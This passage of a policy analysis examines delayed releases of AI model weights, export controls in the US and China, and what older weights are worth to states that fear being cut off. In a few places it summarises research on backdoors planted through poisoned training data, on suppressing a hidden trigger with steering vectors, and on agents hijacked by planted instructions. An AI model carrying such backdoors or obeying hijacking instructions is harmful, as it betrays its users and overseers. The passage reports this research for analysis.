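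Musk's promise had a different weakness. It carried no penalty, so a late release brought xAI only some embarrassment. A government could remedy this by having the provider deposit an encrypted copy of the weights when it first deploys the model. If enough of the other key-holders agreed that the release date had passed, they could unlock them without the provider's help. That protects against delay but makes it harder for the provider to stop a release if it discovers a danger at the last moment.

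### Antitrust protection in exchange for releases

The Manhattan Institute's plan would give American companies a reason to release models on schedule. Competition law makes it risky for rivals to coordinate, even on security, so AI laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them work together against threats such as theft and distillation. Under the plan, laboratories that used this protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once independent evaluators had judged them safe enough. A company that fell behind could presumably lose the protection, so the requirement would have some force that Musk's promise lacked.

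The institute's main concern is Chinese competition. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads of open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and American models for 36.5%. The institute partly blames the irregular timing of American releases, which software developers can't plan around. It also notes that Hugging Face's staff used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to investigate a break-in by AI agents in July 2026. They ran it on their own servers after the safeguards on frontier models blocked their requests for help analysing the attack.

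The plan needs models that are good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and not so revealing that they threaten the developer's business. The institute concedes that few models would meet all three conditions. Going by the measured lags, if a developer waited a year to release a closed model's weights, an open model would usually have overtaken it already. At the recent pace of OpenAI and Anthropic, a company that released each model's weights when its successor arrived would be publishing weights about three months old. Those models could compete, but they would often still be ahead of every open model in cyber capabilities.

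The proposal is a poor model for a treaty built on depreciation, because the institute wants weights that still have a commercial advantage, whereas the argument from ageing supports release only once that advantage has mostly gone. The exchange it proposes is still useful, since a government can offer a company something valuable that the company will lose if it stops releasing, and can leave the safety judgement to independent evaluators.

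### Small copies after a short delay

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a legal requirement instead, and rely on the released model's size rather than its age to limit the danger. Any laboratory that deployed a frontier model would have to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months, trained on the same data and then distilled from the larger model. The analog could have 0.5% to 5% as many weights as the original, so a model with 1.6 trillion weights would need an analog with 8 to 80 billion.

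Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, want outside researchers to use the analogs to develop safety methods that also work on the large models. They cite experiments with steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that change its behaviour. One team planted a hidden trigger that made small models misbehave, then found a vector that suppressed the trigger in a model with half a billion weights. The same vector, translated for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, reduced the trigger's success rate from about 100% to under 5%. This is encouraging, but those models are only three to six times larger than the first, while an analog could be 200 times smaller than its original.

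They estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of the frontier model, with $70,053 of that going to initial training. A version with 80 billion weights would cost perhaps ten times as much, which a leading developer could still easily afford. After a voluntary first year, regulators could fine a laboratory that failed to publish or temporarily suspend its future releases. Before publishing, the laboratory would have to check that the analog did not help people misuse the larger model, and it could use the full three months for this.

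A frontier model doesn't age much in three months, since open models usually need longer to match it. The scheme's safety therefore depends on the analog being weak. The analog may not stay weak, because small models have tended to reach the frontier's earlier performance within about a year, and distilling the analog from the newest model would make it stronger still.

Upadhyay and colleagues compare their scheme to the American law on generic drugs, which gives a company a period of exclusive sales before competitors may make the same medicine. The comparison fits the delayed release of full weights better, because their scheme gives researchers a deliberately weaker analog almost at once. A state that wanted protection against losing access could use an analog for simple work, but it would still depend on the provider for anything that needed the full model.

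## Which export rules loosen as the technology ages?

Unlike DeepSeek's tiers, which bind only DeepSeek, an export control binds every company in a country. Two governments have written controls on model weights that depend partly on what other models can do. The United States issued one in January 2025 and never enforced it, and China published a draft of another in October 2026.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

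A fixed threshold is a set number, such as an amount of training compute. The compute used to train a model doesn't change afterward, so a model that starts above the threshold stays above it until officials change the rule. A moving threshold, like those in DeepSeek's tiers, compares the model with other models, so a model can drop below it without changing.

Fixed thresholds are easier to obey because a developer knows before training starts whether it will need a licence, while moving thresholds adapt without new legislation. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 calls for both qualities, in rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely" but also have "the flexibility to be adapted".

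As training methods improve, a fixed limit on computing can treat equally capable models differently. Suppose exporters need a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, which is the estimate for pre-training. A company that used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would need a licence to export its model. By 2027 a competitor could train an equally capable model with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations and export it without a licence, while the first company would still need one for its older model.

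### The American control on weights

The American control on model weights was part of a larger rule on AI chips, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. It added model weights to the American control list as entry ECCN 4E091. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, traces that threshold to a 2023 executive order by President Biden.

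The BIS (2025) rule required a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. Officials would start from a presumption of denial for recipients headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed partners, such as Japan and Germany. Companies from the listed countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely, for example on dedicated machines. If an interface could leak the whole file within six months, they had to restrict it to a narrow, reviewed API. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained in a data centre with American-controlled chips, and later fine-tuned or compressed versions.

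The control applied only to closed models, so published weights were exempt. The security guidelines also stated that they did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". An American company could therefore have published a model's weights online without a licence, but would have needed one to send them privately to a ministry in Brazil.

The moving part was a note to the entry. It exempted any model trained with fewer operations than were needed to train one as capable as the most advanced published model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. In effect, the threshold was

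*threshold = max(10²⁶, P)*

where *P* is the number of operations needed to match the best published model. If someone published a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the threshold would rise to that level, and closed models trained with less computing would no longer need a licence. A company unsure of its position could ask BIS to confirm that its model was exempt.

The note seems intended to exempt closed models that were weaker than the best open one, but it compares amounts of computing rather than abilities. Followers usually need much less computing than leaders. According to ChinaTalk, Epoch AI puts the most heavily trained Chinese models at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the fixed limit. If one of them outperformed an American closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶, the note, read literally, would not exempt the American model, because it used more computing. Its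 owner would have to argue that the number "needed" should be calculated with the older, less efficient methods. The two estimates could easily differ tenfold, so the exemption might never have applied to the old models it seemed designed for.

### Nothing general has replaced it

In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal withdrawal took another 18 months. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a new rule released on 16 November 2026 and due to take effect on 19 November removed the entry on weights, the related rule on foreign-made weights and the system of country tiers.

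The new rule controls chips and access to them. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. An Nvidia H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Because the limit is fixed, fewer of the newer, more powerful chips will be needed to reach it. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned users that file monthly reports.

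Controls on computing can reach hardware that is already abroad, but not weights that have been copied. If a foreign data centre with covered chips later starts renting more than the permitted amount of computing to a Chinese company, it needs American authorisation. Centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The Commerce Department can still act against a particular model. Its order to Anthropic of 12 June 2026 led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Officials withdrew the order within weeks, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin of 6 July. Both models were still new, so ageing was not the reason.

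### China's draft of October 2026

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement 48 to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI (商务部, 2026). The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts 6 of the 23 as prohibited and 17 as requiring a licence.

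One restricted item covers the core technology of large models, including weights, source code and architecture. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists three tests, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- the developer trained the model with at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, which is another word for weights;
- the model ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

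The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) connects the size and ranking tests with models trained on "important data", information whose leak could endanger national security. Both law firms treat training on such data as a separate reason for control. Their reading seems better because they describe the draft item by item. A model trained on important data also remains restricted however many others overtake it, unless an exception applies, such as the one for data that anyone can legally obtain.

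No Chinese model released by 20 October is thought to have passed 10²⁶ operations, according to ChinaTalk, but four have more than 2 trillion parameters, among them Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The size test is a better measure of Chinese models because many of them save computing by using only a small part of their weights for each answer, so a limit on operations makes them look weaker than they are. A developer could avoid the size test by stopping just short of 2 trillion parameters, but the industry is moving towards larger models. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion.

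The proposed treatment also depends on how a foreign user gets the model. In a question-and-answer statement reproduced by ITHome, the ministry explained that the main issue is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country:

| How a foreign user gets a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, a website or an app | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
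| From the developer's own cloud abroad | An export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| As a full set of weights to run independently | An export that needs a licence |
| As an open release to everyone | Eligible for an automatic licence, and outside the controls once public |

The ministry says automatic licensing gives clearance more or less as soon as an application is filed. Shivam cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who told the *South China Morning Post* that it is unclear how this will work in practice.

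Like the American rule, the draft would make it easier to publish weights than to give them to one foreign government. A Chinese provider offering weights under a treaty would need an ordinary licence. The ministry promises extra help with exports to members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but has not said whether that would cover full weights of restricted models.

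### Overtaken in rank, but not in size

Suppose two Chinese companies each launch a model as a hosted service in January 2027 and keep the weights private. One has 2.4 trillion parameters and the other has 1 trillion. Each company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations and no important data, and both models rank in the world's top ten. By November, twelve newer models are better than both.

| | 2.4 trillion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
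|---|---|---|
| January, in the top ten | Needs a licence for its size and rank | Needs a licence for its rank |
| November, outside the top ten | Still needs a licence for its size | Needs no licence |

In November the owner of the smaller model can sell its weights abroad without a licence. The owner of the larger one cannot, even if the two models perform equally well and the larger one is more expensive to run. The ministry could raise the limit, and it promises to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue as the field develops. But officials would have to decide to make either change, whereas the smaller model became exempt without such a decision, because its competitors improved.

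A model may take longer to leave the top ten than to lose first place. Five months after Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on Epoch AI's index, five other models had since held the lead, so it could still have ranked sixth. ChinaTalk lists overall performance, specialised skills, global usage, safety and training efficiency among the grounds for a top-ten place under the draft, and notes that the draft does not name an official ranking. A cheap old model might stay restricted because many people use it, long after better ones exist.

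The test applies "at the time of export", so the choice of date matters. Models near tenth place often differ by less than the measurement error, so a company could wait for a week when a ranking put its model eleventh and export it then. The recipient would still have the weights if the model returned to the top ten the following month.

ChinaTalk points out that the draft also gives developers of large models an incentive to publish their weights before the rule becomes final instead of delaying release, because weights that are already public are exempt. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, during the comment period, though nothing suggests that the draft was the reason.

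Comments closed on 15 November 2026, and the rule was apparently still not final on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) referred to the changes as a proposal. Only a temporary registration requirement is in force. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to tell the ministry who will receive it and for what purpose. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a requirement, and thinks the government is collecting data before it decides what to license.

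### Two precedents from the chip industry

Governments have more experience of letting older chip technology go abroad. Taiwan allows TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, to use a manufacturing process in a foreign plant only if the process is at least two generations behind the best one in Taiwan. The rule used to require a gap of one generation. When TSMC started mass production of 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025, its first Arizona plant was making 4-nanometre chips, which belong to the 5-nanometre generation. Once Taiwan moves to the generation after 2 nanometres, TSMC could take 3-nanometre production abroad.

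TSMC has built plants in the United States and Japan but has kept its most advanced production in Taiwan. The rule is probably only part of the reason, because TSMC has its own reasons to start new processes near its main research teams. The rule measures the gap from Taiwan's own best process, so a careless foreign competitor cannot loosen it.

US policy on selling Nvidia chips to China has depended more on individual decisions. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue, while the newer Blackwell chips remained barred. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below a fixed performance limit of 21,000 units. The H200 has about 15,800 units, more than six times as many as the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China. Officials raised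 the limit after more powerful chips had come out, and no formula requires them to raise it again.

The approvals led to few sales at first. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chips, and by late February 2026 Nvidia had reported no revenue from H200 sales in China. Supporters hoped that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while critics feared that they would help China train stronger models. There were too few sales to test either view.

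Both chip policies leave the provider with some control, which a developer gives up when it releases a model's weights. TSMC runs its foreign plants itself, and a plant needs a steady supply of materials, spare parts and skilled engineers. The United States can stop further sales of the H200, and a buyer cannot copy the chips it already has. If officials loosen a chip rule too early, the damage is limited to the chips or plants that went abroad before they tighten it again.

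### Other companies' releases decide the level

Judging releases by marginal risk lets the least careful developer set the standard, and the American exemption would have given that standard legal force. If one developer had published an untested model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to match, closed models trained with fewer operations than that would no longer have needed export licences. BIS could not have stopped a developer abroad from doing this, and the exemption did not require anyone to check whether the closed models were dangerous.

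The exemption also fitted poorly with BIS's reasons for the control. BIS cited warnings from American agencies that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. These dangers depend on what a model can do, however it compares with other models. A combined benchmark score is a poor guide to them, since a published model could beat a closed one at mathematics and still be worse at virology.

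China's ranking test has a different problem, because a model drops out of the top ten when ten others are better, even if nobody can download them. If all ten were hosted behind safety filters, the overtaken model could be the most capable one whose weights a foreign buyer could get, yet its rank would no longer trigger a licence requirement. It could still need a licence under the size test or the separate items on cyberattack tools. The draft's exemption for public technology is narrower than the American one because it covers only what has been published, not private models of similar ability.

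Parts of the Chinese draft do address absolute hazard. The ministries propose to prohibit exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and evades detection, if it meets certain performance thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They would also prohibit exports of techniques for altering pathogens through gain-of-function research, which can make a microbe more infectious or harmful. AI technology that is already public is exempt from all the AI controls, including the ban on malicious code, but the announcement makes no such exception for the pathogen techniques.

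A government could add this kind of ban to a ranking test. Exporters could then send an overtaken model abroad only if it also stayed below a fixed limit on help with biological weapons and cyberattacks when evaluators tested it without safeguards. Competitors' releases would still loosen the commercial restriction but would not change the limit on dangerous abilities.

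## Would older weights reassure a state that fears being cut off?

A state that gives up building its own frontier models wants its tax offices, schools and hospitals to be able to keep using AI whatever the provider later decides. A copy of older weights gives it part of that assurance. How much depends on what the state uses AI for and whether it keeps receiving newer copies.

### What foreign users lost in June 2026

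The best-documented case of foreign users losing a frontier model is the American order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, with no details of the security concern (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Until then, Washington had used such controls only against the chips that train models, never against a model itself (Graylin and Rosenwasser, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, 2026). The government never published the order in its official register (Mondaq, *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*).

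Access came back unevenly. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned for everyone on 1 July. Mythos 5, the version for cyberdefence, went first to selected American organisations, and according to Mondaq, only approved US institutions could use it in the second half of July. Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* reports that Indian companies and government agencies had started evaluating Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity earlier in June. They were among those left waiting.

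Older weights would not have helped any of these users much. The order covered two models that were three days old, and Anthropic said all its other models would keep running. A state with a copy of a year-old model would have lost as much that evening as a state without one. A government can end access within hours, as this case shows, but a copy of old weights would help only if access to older models were also cut off, which the United States has not ordered.

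Most foreign customers could not use OpenAI's next model when it launched. At the US government's request, the company at first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. They add that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. A provider's government can therefore influence future models without taking away anything customers already have.

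### What a copy does and does not guarantee

If the state has the weights and computers to run them, every service it has built on the model keeps working. The model's answers won't change unless the state changes them, and nobody abroad can add a filter, raise the price or read the requests. The state can also adapt the model. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model. Anysphere would still have that base if Moonshot stopped publishing weights.

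The state's own engineers have to maintain the copy, including fixing its safeguards if someone finds a way around them. The model's training data also stops at a fixed date, so the state has to supply newer laws or medical guidelines with each request or train the model further.

Even running the weights can require the developer's help. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has several unusual design features, so ordinary software could not run it. Moonshot therefore released software support with the weights on 27 July (Bunea 2026, *Kimi K3*). Chip makers also adapted their own programs, which was worth doing because anyone could download the model. A closed model that went to a single government would attract no such effort, so a treaty would have to require the provider to hand over its software and documentation too.

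### Computers for a model of 2.8 trillion parameters

Kimi K3 illustrates the hardware a state would need, because it is among the largest models anyone can download. Its parameters, about 2.78 trillion of them, would take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, a common format. Moonshot stores most of them in half a byte each, which reduces the file to 1.56 terabytes.

The computer must keep nearly all of this in the fast memory attached to its AI chips, although Kimi K3 uses only about 103 billion parameters to produce each token. The model consists largely of "experts", blocks of weights that specialise during training, and at each layer it uses 16 of 896. The chips have to hold them all because the next token may need different ones.

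AMD (2026) ran the model on one server with eight of its MI355X chips:

| Memory on each chip | GiB |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 288 |
| The chip's share of the weights | 191 |
| Working memory for one text of a million tokens | 14 |
| Left for other software | 83 |

A state using other chips would need more of them. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips together have 1,536 gigabytes of memory, slightly less than the weights alone require, so the state would need a second server. With the older H100, which has 80 gigabytes, it would need at least 20 chips.

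A ministry can try out the model on one server, but a national service needs many. AMD's test setup accepted at most 64 requests at a time. At that limit, serving 10,000 officials at once would take 157 servers, or 1,256 chips in total. This is only a rough upper estimate, because engineers could probably serve more people per server and AMD made no claims about speed.

A state that has the weights but too few chips depends on chip suppliers instead of the model's developer. AMD and Nvidia are American companies, and Washington already requires licences to export advanced chips to several countries. It cannot switch off a server that a state has bought, but it can block the sale of replacements. Lawfare compares the spread of Chinese open-weight models to China's earlier exports of telecom equipment. Ethiopia came to depend on its Chinese-supplied network, and it took years and a second Chinese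 supplier to regain some bargaining power. A state would be safer if it bought the chips, with enough spares for several years, before it signed the treaty.

### Withholding the successors

A provider that cannot recall old weights can still refuse to hand over newer ones. The state keeps its copy, but that copy falls behind newer models, so the refusal works as a slow cut-off.

Suppose a provider promises to hand over each model twelve months after first deploying it, with a transfer every six months. At month 12 it delivers the model it deployed at month 0 and announces that it will make no more transfers. Suppose also, as in the earlier illustration, that a model's value in a contest halves for every six months it trails the newest one.

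| Month | Age of the state's newest weights | Value in a contest, compared with the newest model | Value if transfers had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 25% | 25% |
| 12 (last transfer) | 12 months | 25% | 25% |
| 18 | 18 months | 12.5% | 25% |
| 24 | 24 months | 6% | 25% |

Withholding future weights is a slow way for the provider to punish a state for cheating. If the provider discovers at month 12 that the state has secretly been training a frontier model, it could end hosted access the same day. Withholding weights has no effect until the next transfer is due at month 18, and the state keeps every model it has already received.

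The state may see the same events differently. Perhaps it has kept all its promises, and a new government in the provider's country wants concessions on trade. The numbers in the table still apply, so by month 24 the state's weights are worth a quarter of what the treaty had led it to expect, although nobody has taken them back.

Rapid ageing therefore gives the provider its leverage and makes the state insecure. If the weights' contest value halved only every twelve months, the refusal would deprive the state of half of that value by month 24 instead of three-quarters. The state would be safer, but the provider would have a weaker threat and would have given away more by releasing the weights. In a contest, anything that makes the release easier for the provider to accept also makes it less useful to the state.

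An early deposit, the remedy suggested for late releases such as xAI's, would also delay the cut-off. If the provider gives the key-holders an encrypted copy of each model at first deployment, then by month 12 they hold the models deployed at months 6 and 12, and can unlock them on schedule at months 18 and 24. The state stays at 25% for the full two years and has a year's warning before its position worsens, to look for another supplier or restart its own training. The provider could no longer punish the state quickly unless enough key-holders accepted its accusation and refused to unlock the models. Neutral states would then help decide who broke the treaty, which seems better for both sides than leaving the decision to the provider.

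### Chinese open weights as a live example

Many countries already depend on foreign developers for newer models, which those developers may stop publishing. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, received money from the government's AI programme and is built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think is too.

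Companies can stop releasing weights for ordinary commercial reasons. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported that Alibaba and Z.ai were offering some new models only as hosted services because they needed the revenue. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen had warned Europeans not to count on commercial companies to keep releasing weights.

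The Chinese government could stop all Chinese open-weight releases at once. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) says the options went as far as barring public release. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* says any limits might cover only future models, since copies of published ones would stay online. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release basic models freely, review frontier models for security and keep the most sensitive ones at home.

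If that happened, Singapore would still have Sea-Lion, but its engineers would have no newer Qwen to build the next version on. They would have few alternatives, because Chinese companies provided nearly all current open-weight language models in July 2026, according to Transpacifica. If several countries had strong publishers, no single country could impose a slow cut-off. While anyone can download a model about six months behind the frontier, a state gains little from receiving year-old treaty weights and loses little if the provider stops sending them. Treaty weights matter most to a state that expects public releases to stop, or that needs a skill in which open models trail the frontier by more than the release delay.

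### Where an older model is enough

Some uses of AI remain just as valuable when others have better models. A model that translates tax letters accurately in 2026 will translate them just as accurately in 2028. The same applies to summarising case files, answering questions about benefits or transcribing a doctor's notes, but the state pays more per answer than it would with a newer model.

American companies' choices suggest that much everyday work doesn't need the best model. Uren cites a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives that used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of the American tokens it handled went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told the committees that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Price explains much of this, since American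 models cost up to 30 times as much per token. But the open models these companies use are only months old, so their choices are weak evidence about a two-year-old model.

Education is a mixed case. An old model can explain fractions well. But if students elsewhere learn to work with much better systems, the state's own graduates may be at a disadvantage when they compete for jobs, even though nothing has got worse in the classroom.

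Cyber defence is much more sensitive to a model's age. A two-year-old model can still find the flaws it could find when new, which helps against attackers with similar tools, but it will miss flaws that an attacker's newer model finds. Neehar Pathare, who runs the Indian security company 63SATS Cybertech, told Financial Express that the June cut-off had created a "dangerous asymmetry of defence". Anthropic had at first switched the models off for Americans too, so there was little asymmetry until selected American organisations got Mythos 5 back and foreign ones did not.

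Control over a model can sometimes matter more than its capability, as it did when hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in. A defender may be better off with an older model that does what it asks than with a newer one that refuses.

The military value of a state's model depends on which model its opponent has. A state with 24-month-old weights would be at a disadvantage against a rival with current ones. If its likely opponents received the same old weights under the treaty, it would be level with them and behind only the provider. A state that worries about its neighbours might therefore accept quite old weights, but one that worries about the provider would not.

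### What the guarantee is worth to the state

These uses can be combined in a rough estimate of what the copy is worth each year:

*V = q × (S + C × 2^(−a/6)) − H*

Here *q* is the chance that the state loses hosted access that year, and *S* is the value of services an old model can handle. *C* is the value the newest model would have in contests, *a* is the age of the state's weights in months, and *H* is the yearly cost of keeping computers ready. The formula assumes no equally good model is free to download.

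Take two states that would each get $1 billion a year from the best hosted model and would spend $50 million a year on standby computers. One mostly wants public services (*S* = $400 million, *C* = $600 million). The other mostly wants military and cyber help (*S* = $100 million, *C* = $900 million). The copy is worth having if the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds:

| | Weights 12 months old | Weights 24 months old |
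|---|---|---|
| Mostly public services | 9% | 11% |
| Mostly contests | 15% | 32% |

The first state hardly cares whether its weights are one or two years old. The second would have to think a cut-off twice as likely to justify the cost of keeping the older weights running. Using the computers for other work in normal times would lower *H* and make the copy attractive to both. A fear of sudden disruption would also make it attractive, because a hospital that loses its software overnight suffers more than a year's average value suggests. Having the copy may also reduce *q*, because there is less to gain from threatening a state that can fall back on its own copy.

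### What governments and analysts ask for

At the G7 summit in June 2026, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that relied on them, according to Mondaq. The Decoder reports that the European Commission said the cut-off further illustrated why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) argues that American developers also face a risk, because until Congress acts, their flagship products can be suspended with little warning.

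Older weights provide sovereignty in only some senses of the word. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy defines sovereignty as being able to use critical technology even during a geopolitical conflict, without being self-sufficient. A copy of old weights fits that definition well. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, on the 2025 US export rule, predicted that countries outside the closest circle of US allies would want something similar, a mid-tier set of AI technology that would give them enough autonomy.

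Others want to build models themselves. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said Europe needed to develop and run its own, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment on the scale of Airbus. A treaty that offered old weights in return for limits on training would require such people to give up what they want. In India, Pratyush Kumar, who co-founded the AI company Sarvam, defined sovereign AI as being able to use and improve AI systems within one's own perimeter, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026). Having the weights allows much of that, since the holder can train them further, but only if the treaty's limits permit further training.

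Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can compete with models like Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. This addresses the weakness in the 24-month example, because a trade penalty can make it costly for a provider to withhold successors. Weights and penalties would work better together than either alone, because the state could keep services running on its copy during the dispute.

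European businesses have been less worried than their governments. Francesca Musiani of the French research centre CNRS says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most businesses put productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty. If a government kept an old model in reserve while its companies built on the newest hosted one, a cut-off would still disrupt most of the economy.

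China's draft export controls raise the question of whether the open-weight models that many people saw as the alternative will have successors. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October 2026 CNAS commentary on AI sovereignty, Vivek Chilukuri sees the controls as a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not stopping the flow of open models now but is making clear that it can. The House committees have the reverse of Macron's fear. They worry that America will come to depend on Chinese models, and they call this a deliberate Chinese strategy. Uren notes that their remedies include building up America's own open-weight models, which would give other countries a second source.

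## How long should the delay be?

A provider that promises weights after a delay has to choose a number of months. Let *L* be that release delay and *M* the open-weight lag. On the day the provider hands over a model, the model is *L* months old, and anyone can already download one about as good as the best closed model of *M* months ago. The release therefore gives the recipient

*gain = max(0, M − L)*

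months of progress beyond what it could have downloaded. The gain cannot fall below zero because nobody has to use the weights.

Epoch AI puts *M* at about four months for general ability, and the longer estimates for cyber skills are around seven:

| Release delay *L* | Gain if *M* = 4 | Gain if *M* = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months | 0 | 1 month |
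| 12 months | 0 | 0 |

The same formula describes what the provider gives up, since a provider loses little by handing over something the recipient could get elsewhere. A delay long enough that the provider loses nothing therefore gives the recipient nothing new. A shorter delay can still suit both sides if they value the extra months differently. A state that runs hospitals on the weights may gain a lot from four months of progress, while a provider that sells mainly to other countries loses little. If the two are military rivals, one side's gain is roughly the other's loss.

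The rows also show a problem with choosing one delay for all skills. A release after six months would not advance general ability, but it would advance hacking by a month, and hacking is one of the skills a provider has most reason to hold back. The provider would have to set *L* by the dangerous skill with the longest lag, which could be biology, where the lag has not been measured.

The average lag is not a safe choice either, because *M* varies from model to model. Suppose it is equally likely to be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 months, which is close to the range among record-setting open models. The average is six months, but a six-month delay leaves a gain of zero in three cases, two months in one and four months in another, for an average of 1.2 months. Only a delay of at least ten months would eliminate the gain in every case.

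The receiving state's gain also shrinks after each handover as open models improve. With *M* = 7, *L* = 3 and a transfer every six months, the gain is four months of progress on delivery day. It falls to zero four months later, two months before the next model arrives. Over the six months, the gain averages 1.3 months.

### What a redundant copy can still offer

With a twelve-month delay, a state would usually receive a model no better than one it could already download for free. It might still want the provider's copy, partly because most strong open models are Chinese, and the Manhattan Institute lists reasons to be cautious about them. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned topics sensitive to Beijing, such as Tibet. Research by Anthropic and AISI showed that 250 poisoned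 documents in the training data can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone triggers it. The institute concedes that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model.

This argument works only for a state that trusts the provider more than it trusts Chinese developers. A state that wants the weights because it fears the provider's government also has to worry about backdoors in the provider's weights.

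The provider's model may also come with better testing. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American models to be hijacked, which means following instructions planted by an outsider. Hijacking matters more than malicious requests to a ministry that runs its own model, because its agents read letters and emails from strangers. But OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so a state can get this protection without a treaty.

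Permission to use the model adds even less. According to the institute, 81% of Chinese open models with more than 20 billion parameters carry one of two very permissive licences, against 29% of American ones. But a treaty, unlike a download, would entitle the state to demand the next generation, along with the software and documentation needed to run it.

That claim becomes valuable if open releases dry up. *M* then rises by a month every month, since the best downloadable model stays the same while closed models improve. Suppose *M* is four months when the releases stop, and the provider keeps handing over weights after a twelve-month delay:

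| Months since open releases stopped | *M* | Gain from weights 12 months old |
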